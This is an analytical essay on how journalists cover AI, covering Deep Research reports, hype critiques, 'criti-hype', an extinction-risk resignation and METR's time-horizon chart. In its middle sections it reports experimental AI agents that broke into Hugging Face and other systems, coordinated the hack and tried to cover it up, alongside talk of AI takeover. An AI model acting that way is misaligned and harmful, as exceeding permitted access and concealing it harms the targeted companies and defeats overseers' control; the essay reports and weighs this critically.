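Narayanan's warning about Deep Research, which Read passes on, helps explain how capable journalists come to believe too much without anyone lying to them. When chatbots were new, their fluent conversation impressed people so much that they overlooked the technology's limitations. Deep Research has the same effect by imitating an authoritative paper. Read adds that newer models also inspire confidence by displaying their reasoning step by step.

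People make this mistake because a ten-page paper with sixty references used to take days to write, which showed that somebody had done some reading. Now a model can produce one in minutes. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) quotes Christian Catalini's explanation that AI is making things much cheaper to generate but no cheaper to verify. Catalini thinks this is why the first successful products made chat, pictures and code, which users can inspect fairly easily. A research report is harder to inspect because readers have to open the references.

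Some invented numbers show how misleading a good impression can be. Suppose a report makes 60 factual claims, and each has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that the whole report is free of errors is

0.98^60 ≈ 0.30

A careful reader who checks five of the 60 claims will find nothing wrong about 90% of the time, and will then probably trust the report even though it more likely than not contains a mistake. Checking all 60 at five minutes each would take five hours.

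Some academics have learned to work around this. John Q (2025), in *Is Deep Research deep?*, uses the tool to explore unfamiliar literature for a book on falling birth rates. It gives him long answers and references formatted for his bibliographic software, and he takes steps to make sure the papers exist. Crooked Timber's *Adventures with Deep Research* (2025) describes a worse experience. The writer was nearly ready to publish a report when he noticed that its references were incomplete. He asked for corrections, but each new draft lost material and read worse than the last. When he demanded an explanation, the tool produced a tidy account of "the illusion of continuity" in language models, which may well be correct but came in the same confident format as everything else.

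Citations make checking possible, and the first version of ChatGPT offered none. Read granted in 2025 that asking a model a factual question was no longer always worse than searching Google. The danger is assuming that someone has already checked the references just because they are there. Klein praised his Deep Research report for its quality and speed, but in the passage Read quotes, he doesn't mention whether its references were accurate.

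### Mistakes reporters had made before

Journalists were accepting poor evidence from technology companies before they wrote columns about AGI. *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, Loewinger's May 2024 report for the public radio programme On the Media, includes an interview with Sam Harnett, a former technology reporter. In 2020 Harnett wrote a paper about the coverage of Uber and similar companies, including his own reporting. He found that reporters relied on the same few kinds of story. They tried the service and described the experience, profiled an unusually successful worker, or interviewed a founder as a hero who had overcome obstacles. They also adopted the companies' vocabulary, such as "rideshare" for a ride bought from a stranger.

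Loewinger's guests saw the same kinds of article return with AI. One was the first-person review, such as Roose's account of a two-hour conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which urged him to leave his wife. The podcaster Paris Marx objected that Roose had written as if the chatbot had feelings and intentions. Loewinger asked whether such behaviour from a heavily funded product was news anyway. Marx agreed that it could be, but thought readers who had known chatbots for only three months needed a better explanation of what they were seeing.

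The strongest part of Loewinger's report concerns claims that someone later checked.

| What news outlets repeated | Who checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The median Uber driver in New York makes $90,000 a year | The US Federal Trade Commission | Uber had exaggerated drivers' earnings, and a settlement sent drivers nearly $20 million |
| A Google model learned Bengali without any training in it | Margaret Mitchell, a former head of AI ethics at Google, using Google's public documents | Google had trained the model on Bengali texts |
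| GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam | A researcher at MIT | The 48th percentile, against a comparison group with fewer people who had failed before |
| Devin, an "AI software engineer", does programming jobs alone | Carl Brown, a programmer for 35 years, who repeated a task from the company's video | Brown needed 36 minutes and Devin more than six hours, partly to fix its own errors |

All of these were claims about the present or the past, so testing them required no theory of intelligence. They are the clearest cases of credulity in the dispute, but they are poor evidence that the technology will fail. Uber did change how people get around cities, and Harnett's complaint was that favourable coverage helped such companies grow too big to regulate.

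Devin is an even more awkward example. WIRED covered it in 2024 under a headline saying that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, were the future. A promotional video was bad evidence for that, but within two years programmers were handing their work to agents. Julia Angwin, who described the Devin case to Loewinger, thinks journalists should assess the present and the recent past, not the future. Her rule would have protected readers from the video, but applied strictly, it would also have stopped journalists from telling them in 2024 that a working Devin might be close, the sort of warning Newton and Roose want reporters to give. A reporter can say both that the product doesn't work and that a later one might, if there is separate evidence for the second claim.

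### The word "intelligent"

Defector's *Only Kevin Roose’s Editors Despise Him More Than I Do* objects to the word "intelligent" in a Times article by Roose about whether AI might deserve moral consideration. Roose wrote that experts were taking AI consciousness more seriously as the systems "grow more intelligent". The reply is mostly insults, but it also argues that intelligence is not just a large amount of calculating power, and that even if it were, handing out rights according to it would be monstrous. It adds that a convincing imitation of sadness does not show that anything is sad, and that a person whom nobody loves or asks for advice does not lose any rights.

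The points about rights and imitation are sound, and they apply to anyone who infers feelings from a chatbot's conversation. The point about intelligence is weaker. The writer says people have spent millennia trying to understand intelligence, and answers the question of what it is with a joke, yet declares that these systems lack it in any sense that matters. If nobody knows what intelligence is, a flat denial needs as much support as Roose's casual assertion. The writer also dismisses the whole discussion of AI consciousness as marketing because AI companies promote it. Their promotion is a reason to look for researchers with no ties to them, but it doesn't settle whether AI systems are conscious.

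In the scholarly form of the objection, Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" doesn't name a coherent set of technologies, though people use it as if it did. John McCarthy coined the term in a proposal he wrote with three colleagues to fund a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, so it has helped to raise money from the beginning.

Other researchers find the word hard to avoid. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who wrote in 2023 that some of the models' behaviour appears intelligent and asked what kind of intelligence it could be. By February 2026, Read thought opinion was converging on the view that the models are intelligent in some functional sense but not conscious. Roose could have avoided the dispute by writing "more capable" and naming something the newer systems could do.

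### Real tools and a promised future

In *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, Karpf (2026) writes that "A.I. isn't vaporware" but that "the A.I. future ABSOLUTELY is." He says coding tools have improved significantly, and he won't argue with programmers who find them useful. His example is a website someone made for fun with Claude, where people vote for the most influential Bluesky users. One Bluesky user guessed that the site would have taken more than a hundred hours to build without AI. Karpf calls such progress interesting "but bounded".

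Karpf thinks journalists lose sight of the technology's limits when they call everything AI. In October 2025 the Times published an essay by A.J. Jacobs about trying to live without AI for 48 hours. Jacobs gave up email because Gmail uses machine learning to catch spam. He found AI in the electricity grid and in grocery supply chains, and concluded that he would have to collect rainwater and forage for food. Karpf points out that two days without *generative* AI, meaning chatbots and other programs that produce text or images, would have been trivially easy. Readers who learn that AI already runs the water supply may well find it easier to believe that chatbots will soon run everything else.

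Karpf bases his case against the promised future on history. He read the entire back catalogue of WIRED twice, and in the announcement of his book *Vaporware, Inc.* (2026) he writes that the technology prophecies of the 1990s sound identical to today's. According to Watters's summary of the book in *Make Shift* (2026), technology companies have become "speculative finance companies" that depend on investors' belief in a distant payoff. Hong's *Tech Hype is Cannibalizing the Future* (2026) describes what such promises can leave behind, including virtual university campuses in South Korea that cost millions to develop and attract a few hundred users a day.

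Karpf expects a crash, but he thinks people will go on using AI afterwards, chatting with Google where they used to search. In an interview with Riley (2026), in *Back to the Futurity*, he compares AI to broadband in the dot-com years, when companies built far too much of something valuable. A better model therefore refutes the view that AI is fake and that people will abandon the tools in disappointment, but it doesn't refute Karpf's. He would be wrong if AI came to earn what investors expect. He says SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, is worth its price only if AI becomes 90% of the world economy and SpaceX becomes 90% of AI, and that the same is basically true of Anthropic. Taken literally, each company would need 81% of the world economy, so shareholders in at least one would be disappointed. The figures are surely exaggerated, but investors in rival companies can't all be right to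 expect that theirs will dominate.

Karpf once expected AI to matter about as much as the word processor and doubted that it would count as a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for inventions such as electricity that change most of the economy. He now tells Riley that it probably does count, and that AI keeps passing benchmarks in ways that would have surprised him a year or two earlier. Yet he still calls the industry's stories about the future "obviously false", which is too confident for someone who has repeatedly underestimated AI. The history he tells is a good reason to distrust the dates salesmen give, but it is weak evidence about what the technology can do.

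### Who is answering whom

Read complained that the defenders rarely say whom they are arguing with. Silver seemed to be replying to two tweets, and Klein named nobody. Roose's answer, quoted in Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose*, is that nobody can be a serious critic of AI while "in denial about how useful it is". The article calls that true but hardly worth saying, because nobody really denies that AI has some uses, and accuses Roose of lumping serious critics together with cranks. The rest of the article speculates about his character, arguing that he backs whoever he thinks will win, which would have no bearing on AGI even if it were right.

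Some of the confusion comes from the word "fake". One self-described Luddite, commenting on Read's newsletter, explained that by "AI is fake" they meant the industry's finances, and that the technology itself was obviously real. A defender who responds with a list of useful applications doesn't address this criticism of the finances.

Defenders can fairly say that critics choose easy opponents too. It is easier to mock a lunch app or a conversation with a lovesick chatbot than to answer Roose's claim that people should prepare even if AGI doesn't arrive until 2036. Marcus faulted that column for its string of sentences beginning "I believe", for ignoring Roose's past errors and for accusing sceptics of giving people a false sense of security. Those are objections to Roose's forecast and tone, and the argument for preparing early doesn't depend on either. Read's complaint about urgency comes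 closer to answering that argument, but he still wants journalists to follow closely how AI is affecting work and politics, which is much of what Roose asked for.

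## The charge that warnings of catastrophe also serve as advertising

Roose's advice to prepare early depends on the assumption that a warning does little harm if it turns out to be wrong. Another group of critics, most of them on the left, think it does a lot of harm. In their view, anyone who announces that AI may kill us all is also advertising it, because customers, investors and governments will conclude that the product is immensely powerful.

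### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, gave this complaint its usual name, "criti-hype", in a 2021 essay, "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype". The term means criticism that takes a technology's advertised power for granted and warns of it. Vinsel had noticed that many critics of technology took their picture of it from the companies they were attacking. When a company promises that its product will transform the world, these critics accept that it will but predict that the results will be bad.

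One of Vinsel's examples was social media. Critics said the platforms could control what people think and do, which is close to what the platforms tell advertisers. If the platforms are mediocre at persuasion, those critics have strengthened the sales pitch and probably overlooked more ordinary harms. Vinsel returned to the subject in 2024, complaining that academics who publicly deplore the harms of technology often choose to study products that hardly anyone uses yet, according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*.

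Vinsel's idea soon reached AI. He was the guest on Vice's podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, and he interviewed Bender about what was driving the AI bubble in New Books Network's *Emily M. Bender on AI Hype*. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar argument in their book *The AI Con*, which divides the people who exaggerate AI into boosters and doomers. According to a review in Eye magazine, they think doomers only add to the hype, by inflating the industry's importance while ignoring the damage it already does. Both groups take it for granted that AI will be able to do things like cure cancer or exterminate us.

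Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, adds a political motive. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, an interview for the news programme Democracy Now! (Goodman, 2026), she said that AI companies were making "a ploy for regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules that bind it, even though governments could hold them liable under existing laws.

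_What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?_ (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that even opponents of AI reinforce corporate hype when they protest against "AI" as if it were a single agent, because the word does not refer to any one coherent thing.

A premise shared by a technology's promoters and critics can still be true. In the late 1940s, the physicists who wanted to build a hydrogen bomb and those who wanted to prevent it agreed that it would be enormously destructive, and they were right. Criti-hype is a mistake only when the critic hasn't checked whether the technology is as powerful as claimed, or when it isn't.

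The word has also changed its meaning. Vinsel mainly criticised outsiders who believed too much, whether or not they had an ulterior motive. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a piece for the British campaign Pull the Plug, uses it for exaggerated self-criticism by people in the industry who want their technology to seem potent. Anyone can test Vinsel's charge by finding out what the technology does. Jones's charge also requires evidence of what the speakers intended, which is much harder to get.

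### A summer of rogue agents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous Agents* (2026), this was many Americans' first wake-up call about the dangers of AI. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents of their own.

Much of the coverage treated the software as a character in a story. The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) asked whether we had lost control and told readers that OpenAI's technology had "a mind of its own". *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) collects more extravagant examples. A policy advocate saw "a whole emergent AI society" in the messages the agents had left. A writer at Time called the affair a watershed for human culture. One widely cited blog post described a series of "civilizations",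 the last of which took over part of OpenAI. A congressman wrote about "kamikaze agents".

In Higgins's less dramatic account, OpenAI had told the agents to coordinate and keep a written trail, and hadn't restricted them properly. But Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, cites a 91-page report by outside investigators and describes some 1,200 agents that planned the hack together and then tried to cover it up. That is hard to reconcile with software only doing what its makers asked. One can reject the talk of civilizations and still find the incident alarming.

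Higgins makes a stronger point about what the investigators left out. Their report, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, didn't address how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how far the security breach went. Those omissions matter a lot to anyone trying to infer how powerful the model is, because getting past weak safeguards takes less skill than getting past strong ones.

MIT Technology Review Japan's *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ* (2026) takes the less flattering view that the incident revealed a model whose training had failed, not one that was too clever. These descriptions are compatible, since a badly trained model that can break into another company is both defective and capable.

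### Coxon and the 10 per cent

On 8 September, while reporters were still writing about the hacks, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He evidently expected to be accused of advertising, because his next sentence, quoted in The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026), was "This is not a marketing stunt". Hopkins's *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026) reported that the announcement was viewed 104 million times within a day. Nine days after the post, Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026) described him as the face of AI safety.

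Hopkins, The Brussels Times and Bode all give Coxon's age as 27, while Jones, writing a month later, gives it as 28. Coxon may have had a birthday in between, or Jones may have made a mistake, but 27 is the better-supported age for the day Coxon resigned.

Bode writes that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, while Coxon's own post mentions three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic together. Both can be right, since The Brussels Times reports that he moved to Anthropic only that year. He spent all three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Bode's figure is therefore a fair measure of how well Coxon knew Anthropic, but it is misleading about how well he knew the industry.

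Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He replied publicly that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also admitted Anthropic had no plan yet.

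The story lost some detail as it spread. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) said that some experts inside the labs "privately fear" a double-digit risk, though Hubinger had published his estimate under his own name. Hopkins described Hubinger as Coxon's boss, although they worked on different things and nothing in the story suggests that Coxon reported to him. Jones reported "above 10%" as simply 10%.

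Readers could also easily confuse two different periods. Coxon's "end of the decade" was about four years away, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs until 2036. Suppose the risk were exactly 10% over Hubinger's ten years, and spread evenly. The risk by the end of 2030 would then be

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. Hubinger may not think the risk is even, and he said more than 10%, so this is not his forecast. It only shows that a newspaper can more than double a risk, or halve it, by being careless about the date.

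The 10% also expresses how strongly Hubinger believes something and is not a measurement. An insurer who puts the yearly chance of a flood at 1% can point to records of past floods, but nobody has records of past extinctions by AI. An expert's belief is worth reporting if readers know it is a belief. A reporter could have asked Hubinger what his figure was two years earlier and what evidence would lead him to halve it.

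### Did anyone ask for evidence?

Bode writes that Coxon and others offered "zero evidence", but that outlets including the New York Times still presented Coxon as a brave whistleblower. Jones complains that journalists repeated round numbers and seldom asked how the extinction would happen. Prévost (2026) called the episode a journalistic failure in *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, a column for the French media-criticism site Arrêt sur images. He described the "civilisation" of machines, the prophecy of the "whistleblower" and the extinction probabilities as a single media panic, which he said had delighted the industry.

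Coxon said that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone, and after three years among them he was a competent witness to that. Hubinger confirmed that they believe this, and Hopkins reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, backed Coxon too. But Coxon gave the public little evidence it could examine for the claim that AI actually could kill everyone. The word "whistleblower" obscures this difference because it suggests somebody who reveals hidden facts, while Coxon mostly reported a widespread opinion that many of his colleagues had never hidden.

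Bode overstates his case when he says that Coxon's main concern is software that has "gone sentient". The lines that newspapers quoted from Coxon are about self-improving superintelligence, and a system doesn't need to be conscious to do damage. Jones also goes too far in writing that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. By October 2026, programmers were handing much of their work to AI agents, including at the companies that make them. That is still far from a machine that escapes human control, and Jones is right that reporters should have asked Coxon and Hubinger to describe the steps in between.

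### Who is to blame when a model "goes rogue"

Gebru and Bender's late-September article in MIT Technology Review, titled in English "Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype", criticised the press as well as the companies. They wrote that the media covered each announcement breathlessly, including Coxon's, and that much of the coverage repeated the companies' descriptions of their software as human-like. In their view, companies choose this language to make a product look like an early form of AGI.

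In the summary that opens Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), a Turkish translation of the article, they make their most useful point, which is that words such as "superintelligence" and "rogue models" shift agency from the companies to the products. The same words market the product as superhuman and help the company avoid answering for what it did. Higgins quotes the writer Eryk Salvaggio, who worried about people building and deploying such systems and then pinning the blame "on a system from nowhere".

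This is a good criticism of the headlines. "OpenAI's technology has a mind of its own" leaves out the people who built the system, ran it and failed to contain it. The Associated Press tells reporters not to attribute human characteristics to AI. But calling an AI "rogue" doesn't necessarily excuse anyone. When a tiger escapes from a zoo, people still hold the zoo responsible, and a more dangerous tiger makes the zoo look worse. If the companies chose this language to avoid blame, it worked badly. Columbia Journalism Review reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, state and federal lawmakers of both parties called for investigations and legal action.

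Reporters can describe what a powerful product did and also name the company whose negligence allowed it. For example, they could write, "OpenAI failed to contain its agents, which broke into another company's systems."

### Harms that need no prophecy

Bode says the panic pushed aside other problems, including pollution, the resources AI consumes, harm to workers and artists, and the automation of systems that were already failing people. He adds that technology companies have abandoned climate goals, and that the Trump administration dismissed the people responsible for American cybersecurity preparedness. Those dismissals belonged in any story about AI systems breaking into companies. Bode thinks news organisations prefer stories about apocalypse because they attract clicks without challenging anyone rich.

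*They're Covering the Wrong AI Story* (Downes, 2026) summarises and quotes an article of the same name by the media critic Jeff Jarvis. Jarvis also thinks the press is covering the wrong story, but he wants reporters to examine the beliefs of the men who run AI companies, a cluster of philosophies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. He complains that the press treats these executives as intellectuals and uncritically accepts their claims of "suprahuman power". Downes found the article overstated, crude and too long, but "not wrong".

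Jarvis's argument is in tension with Bode's. If the executives are zealots, as Jarvis says, they presumably believe their own warnings and aren't using them as a trick. Jarvis could still be right that the press should examine those beliefs, since sincere people with billions of dollars may deserve more scrutiny than salesmen.

Warnings of extinction took up much of the front page for a fortnight in September, but the public doesn't seem to have forgotten the nearer harms. In November, two months after Coxon's post, American voters widely rejected the building of data centres, according to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), the notes to an episode of Bender and Hanna's own podcast. Bender and Hanna were gloomier about the politicians, concluding that leading Democrats were responding by courting the technology industry and "AI safety" grifters.

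### What the warnings cost the people who make them

Coxon is a poor example of someone promoting a product, because he left before he could profit from the stock market listing Anthropic was preparing. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that Coxon gave up his equity. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, adds that his stock options would have vested two months later. If his warning raised Anthropic's value, he had just given up his share of the increase.

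Bode replies in effect that Coxon had already made a small fortune. The two accounts don't conflict, since he could have kept what he earned at OpenAI and still given up options at Anthropic. How much giving them up shows about his motives depends on sums nobody has published, and it rules out only a financial motive. Coxon also gained something of value by becoming famous within a day, though he could hardly have counted on that.

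Coxon's fear also predates his job. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026) traces it to his schooldays, when he came across *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about the danger of a rogue AI. That counts strongly against a marketing stunt, but it also weakens his testimony. If he was already worried when he arrived, his years in the labs may have confirmed his fear without causing it, though readers might assume that he changed his mind after seeing something alarming there.

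Other people who issued warnings had less to gain. Futrelle mentions two researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, who announced that they were leaving for METR, which sells no AI models. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation and felt that the Hugging Face incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Although this is an impression rather than a measurement, it isn't a sales pitch. Even Jones, who spends a page making fun of the prophets, writes that the existential threat is "very real", and names bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure.

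Hubinger works for a company that is about to sell shares, but "we have no plan" would be a strange way to advertise it. A firm that wanted to look powerful and responsible would presumably say that the danger was enormous and that it alone had the solution.

The history of the hacking incidents also fits badly with the idea that they were publicity. According to Futrelle, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked a German wiki only after Reuters was on to the story. It confirmed another hack, of the code repository RubyGems, after outside researchers had uncovered it, and insisted that the agents' actions were "benign". Companies don't usually play down events they want to publicize. But Higgins reports that an OpenAI engineering lead called the Hugging Face incident "a watershed moment for computer security" at a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Gebru and Bender add that Anthropic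 seemed proud of its disclosures and Meta reluctant. The industry, and OpenAI itself, included both people who were embarrassed by the incidents and people who saw an opportunity in them, so there was no single strategy.

Fear can be good for business, but it can also hurt it. A host of TBPN, a technology talk show that OpenAI bought in the spring, said on air that wherever there is fear there is "an opportunity for commercial solutions". But Columbia Journalism Review cites a Quinnipiac poll from that September in which 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to follow independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

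A commercial motive doesn't make a claim false. Locksmiths get more business when people fear burglars, but a locksmith who says that your back door won't lock may still be right. The fact that he stands to gain is a reason to check the door yourself.

### The same verdict from the investors

Three days after Coxon resigned, the podcast All-In released an episode called "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" Its hosts are four venture capitalists who want AI to grow fast and without regulation. One of them, David Sacks, a close ally of President Trump, asked what new evidence Coxon had produced and answered, "This is all just vibes." Bode, who regards Trump's circle as corrupt zealots, also used the word "vibes" for Coxon's case.

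Bode and the investors on the All-In podcast agree about the evidence but disagree about the motive. Bode thinks talk of doom helps AI companies, partly by preparing the way for laws that protect them. Chamath Palihapitiya wondered whether Coxon was part of an effort to sink the industry, and Sacks thought the aim was to create a federal department of AI. Bode's explanation and the investors' both fit what Coxon did, but at most one can be right about whom he was helping. Guesses about motive aren't very informative when the same post can be read as propaganda for the industry or against it.

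The investors' own interests deserve the same scrutiny. They have money in technology companies and oppose regulation, so they would like Coxon to be wrong. Sacks's question about evidence was still fair, and pointing out those interests doesn't answer it.

Doctorow (2026), in *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, explains the warnings without assuming a deliberate marketing scheme. He thinks the people inside AI companies have frightened themselves, like children telling ghost stories, and that a company can sincerely panic about ending humanity while it hires salespeople. Doctorow, who also denies that the model "went rogue", gives no proof that this is what happened, but groups of clever people have talked themselves into worse mistakes. If he is right, the warnings are sincere but wrong, and evidence about Coxon's honesty would not reveal the error.

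### How to tell a warning from an advertisement

Evidence can separate a sincere warning from promotion only if it is likelier under one than under the other. In the language of probability, an observation E changes the odds of sincerity like this:

new odds = old odds × P(E if sincere) / P(E if promotional)

Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 50 sincerely worried researchers would resign shortly before their options vested, but only one in 1,000 of those who were promoting the company would. A resignation like Coxon's would then multiply the odds of sincerity by 20. A chief executive's statement that AI could be dangerous would hardly change the odds, because a worried executive and a cynical one would both make it.

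| What to check | A sincere warner would probably... | A promoter would probably... |
|---|---|---|
| Money | lose some by speaking | keep the shares and speak before a sale |
| Regulation | accept liability and rules that slow their own company | prefer rules that mainly burden smaller rivals |
| Incidents | disclose the company's mistakes along with the model's abilities | describe the abilities and skip the mistakes |
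| Private messages | express the same fear to colleagues | sound calm |
| Forecasts | name a result or date that could prove them wrong | keep the danger close but undated |

Coxon does well on the question of financial interest. He has also made a forecast that can be checked. Hopkins reports that Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. The word "could" leaves him some room, but it would count against him if this hadn't happened by then.

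The evidence is much thinner for the companies. In September Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all endorsed a call by Amodei to slow AI down, and MIT Technology Review Japan asked whether they were trying to limit the risk or the damage to their own reputations. Support for a law that made AI companies pay for the damage their agents cause would be stronger evidence than an endorsement, because such a law would cost them a great deal of money. It would also respond to Gebru, who wants governments to apply existing liability laws. Private messages would help too. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has already made one confidential contract public, and later cases could show whether executives sound as frightened in their emails as they do in interviews.

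Even conclusive proof that the warnings are sincere would not show how dangerous the systems are. To judge that, reporters need to know what the systems can do against good defences, and METR's report did not cover that part of the Hugging Face incident. Reporters could start by asking OpenAI to let outside investigators examine the safeguards and publish what they find.

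## What the best-known trend line measures

Most reporters cannot test an AI model's abilities themselves, so they depend on organisations that do. The most famous result of this testing is a chart from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face incident. It plots how long a software task each new model can complete, and the points rise exponentially. The New York Times has called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire", according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of the chart. Roose has compared the chart to Moore's law, the repeated doubling over decades of the number of transistors on a chip. Jacob Steinhardt, writing about AI safety, compared it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide measured at Mauna Loa.

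Both comparisons make the chart look more reliable than it is. Engineers can count transistors and instruments can measure carbon dioxide, but METR has to estimate a time horizon from one set of tasks and one group of human testers, and a different set or group would give different numbers.

News stories often skip that part. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), published on a British radio station's website, attributed to METR the finding that AI "is getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. It added that the latest results had "turned the dial from feverish to panicked". The doubling was in the length of the tasks, and METR's data don't show whether a model that manages two-hour tasks is twice as good as one that manages one-hour tasks.

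### From tasks to a line

The chart first appeared in March 2025 with a paper by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR could use only tasks whose results a program can check, because all the marking is automatic.

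METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and timed them. The paper draws on more than 800 of their attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For two attempts, that means multiplying the times and taking the square root, so one hour and four hours average to two hours instead of two and a half. This limits how much one very slow tester can affect the result. METR had no usable human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

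Next came the models. Each one attempted each task about eight times, and METR recorded every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer, and METR fitted a curve to that decline, separately for each model. In a slightly rearranged form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log2(h / t)))

where t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is exactly one half. That is why METR calls h the 50% time horizon.

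Finally, METR plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. On the line through all the leading models, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The two end points provide a rough check. Going from two seconds to 110 minutes takes 11.7 doublings, which over a little more than six years is about 193 days per doubling.

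The calculation uses release dates only in this last step. Nothing in the curve for an individual model requires later models to do better, or to improve at a steady rate, so the exponential pattern comes from METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise other parts of the method, stress this point and don't challenge the growth itself.

### A worked example

Take an invented model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope b of 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the model's chance of completing it is

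1 / (1 + e^(−0.6 × 2)) ≈ 0.77

The same formula gives its chances on tasks of other lengths.

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 64 hours | 8% |

This model, with its four-hour horizon, fails nearly a quarter of one-hour tasks and completes nearly a quarter of sixteen-hour tasks. Its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the midpoint of that decline, not a sharp limit on what the model can do.

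Suppose an employer wants the model to succeed four times out of five. The odds of success are then 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. Shortening the headline figure of four hours by 2.31 doublings gives an 80% horizon of about 48 minutes, roughly a fifth as long.

Real models behave in much the same way. In METR's paper, 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, though the two have doubled at nearly the same pace. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A headline writer can therefore choose between two accurate numbers, one more than five times the other.

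At a 99% success rate, the invented model's horizon would be a little over a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need about 300 very different tasks in each length range, almost all free of mistakes. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% on tasks of any length.

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that a model completes half of them every time, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR's data for GPT-5 fall in between. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that hosts the chart. A user who knows which third the model always completes can hand those tasks over without worrying much about the average.

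### How people misread the number

On 5 February 2026 MIT Technology Review published an article by Grace Huckins called "This is the most misunderstood graph in AI". *The Graph That Broke the Internet* (2026), a summary from the same day, describes how the chart had spread through social media, boardroom presentations and policy briefings, often with captions saying that AGI was imminent. Huckins treated METR's data as rigorous and valuable but objected to how people used them. METR's staff agreed, and one of them, Sydney Von Arx, told her that people were "reading too much into the graph", according to the journalist Derek Thompson.

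In a post for METR, Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, described the misreadings that bothered him. A five-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, and the most basic misreading is that the model can work alone for five hours. Models usually finish much faster when they succeed, because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. A long list of short jobs also doesn't count as a long task. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them up.

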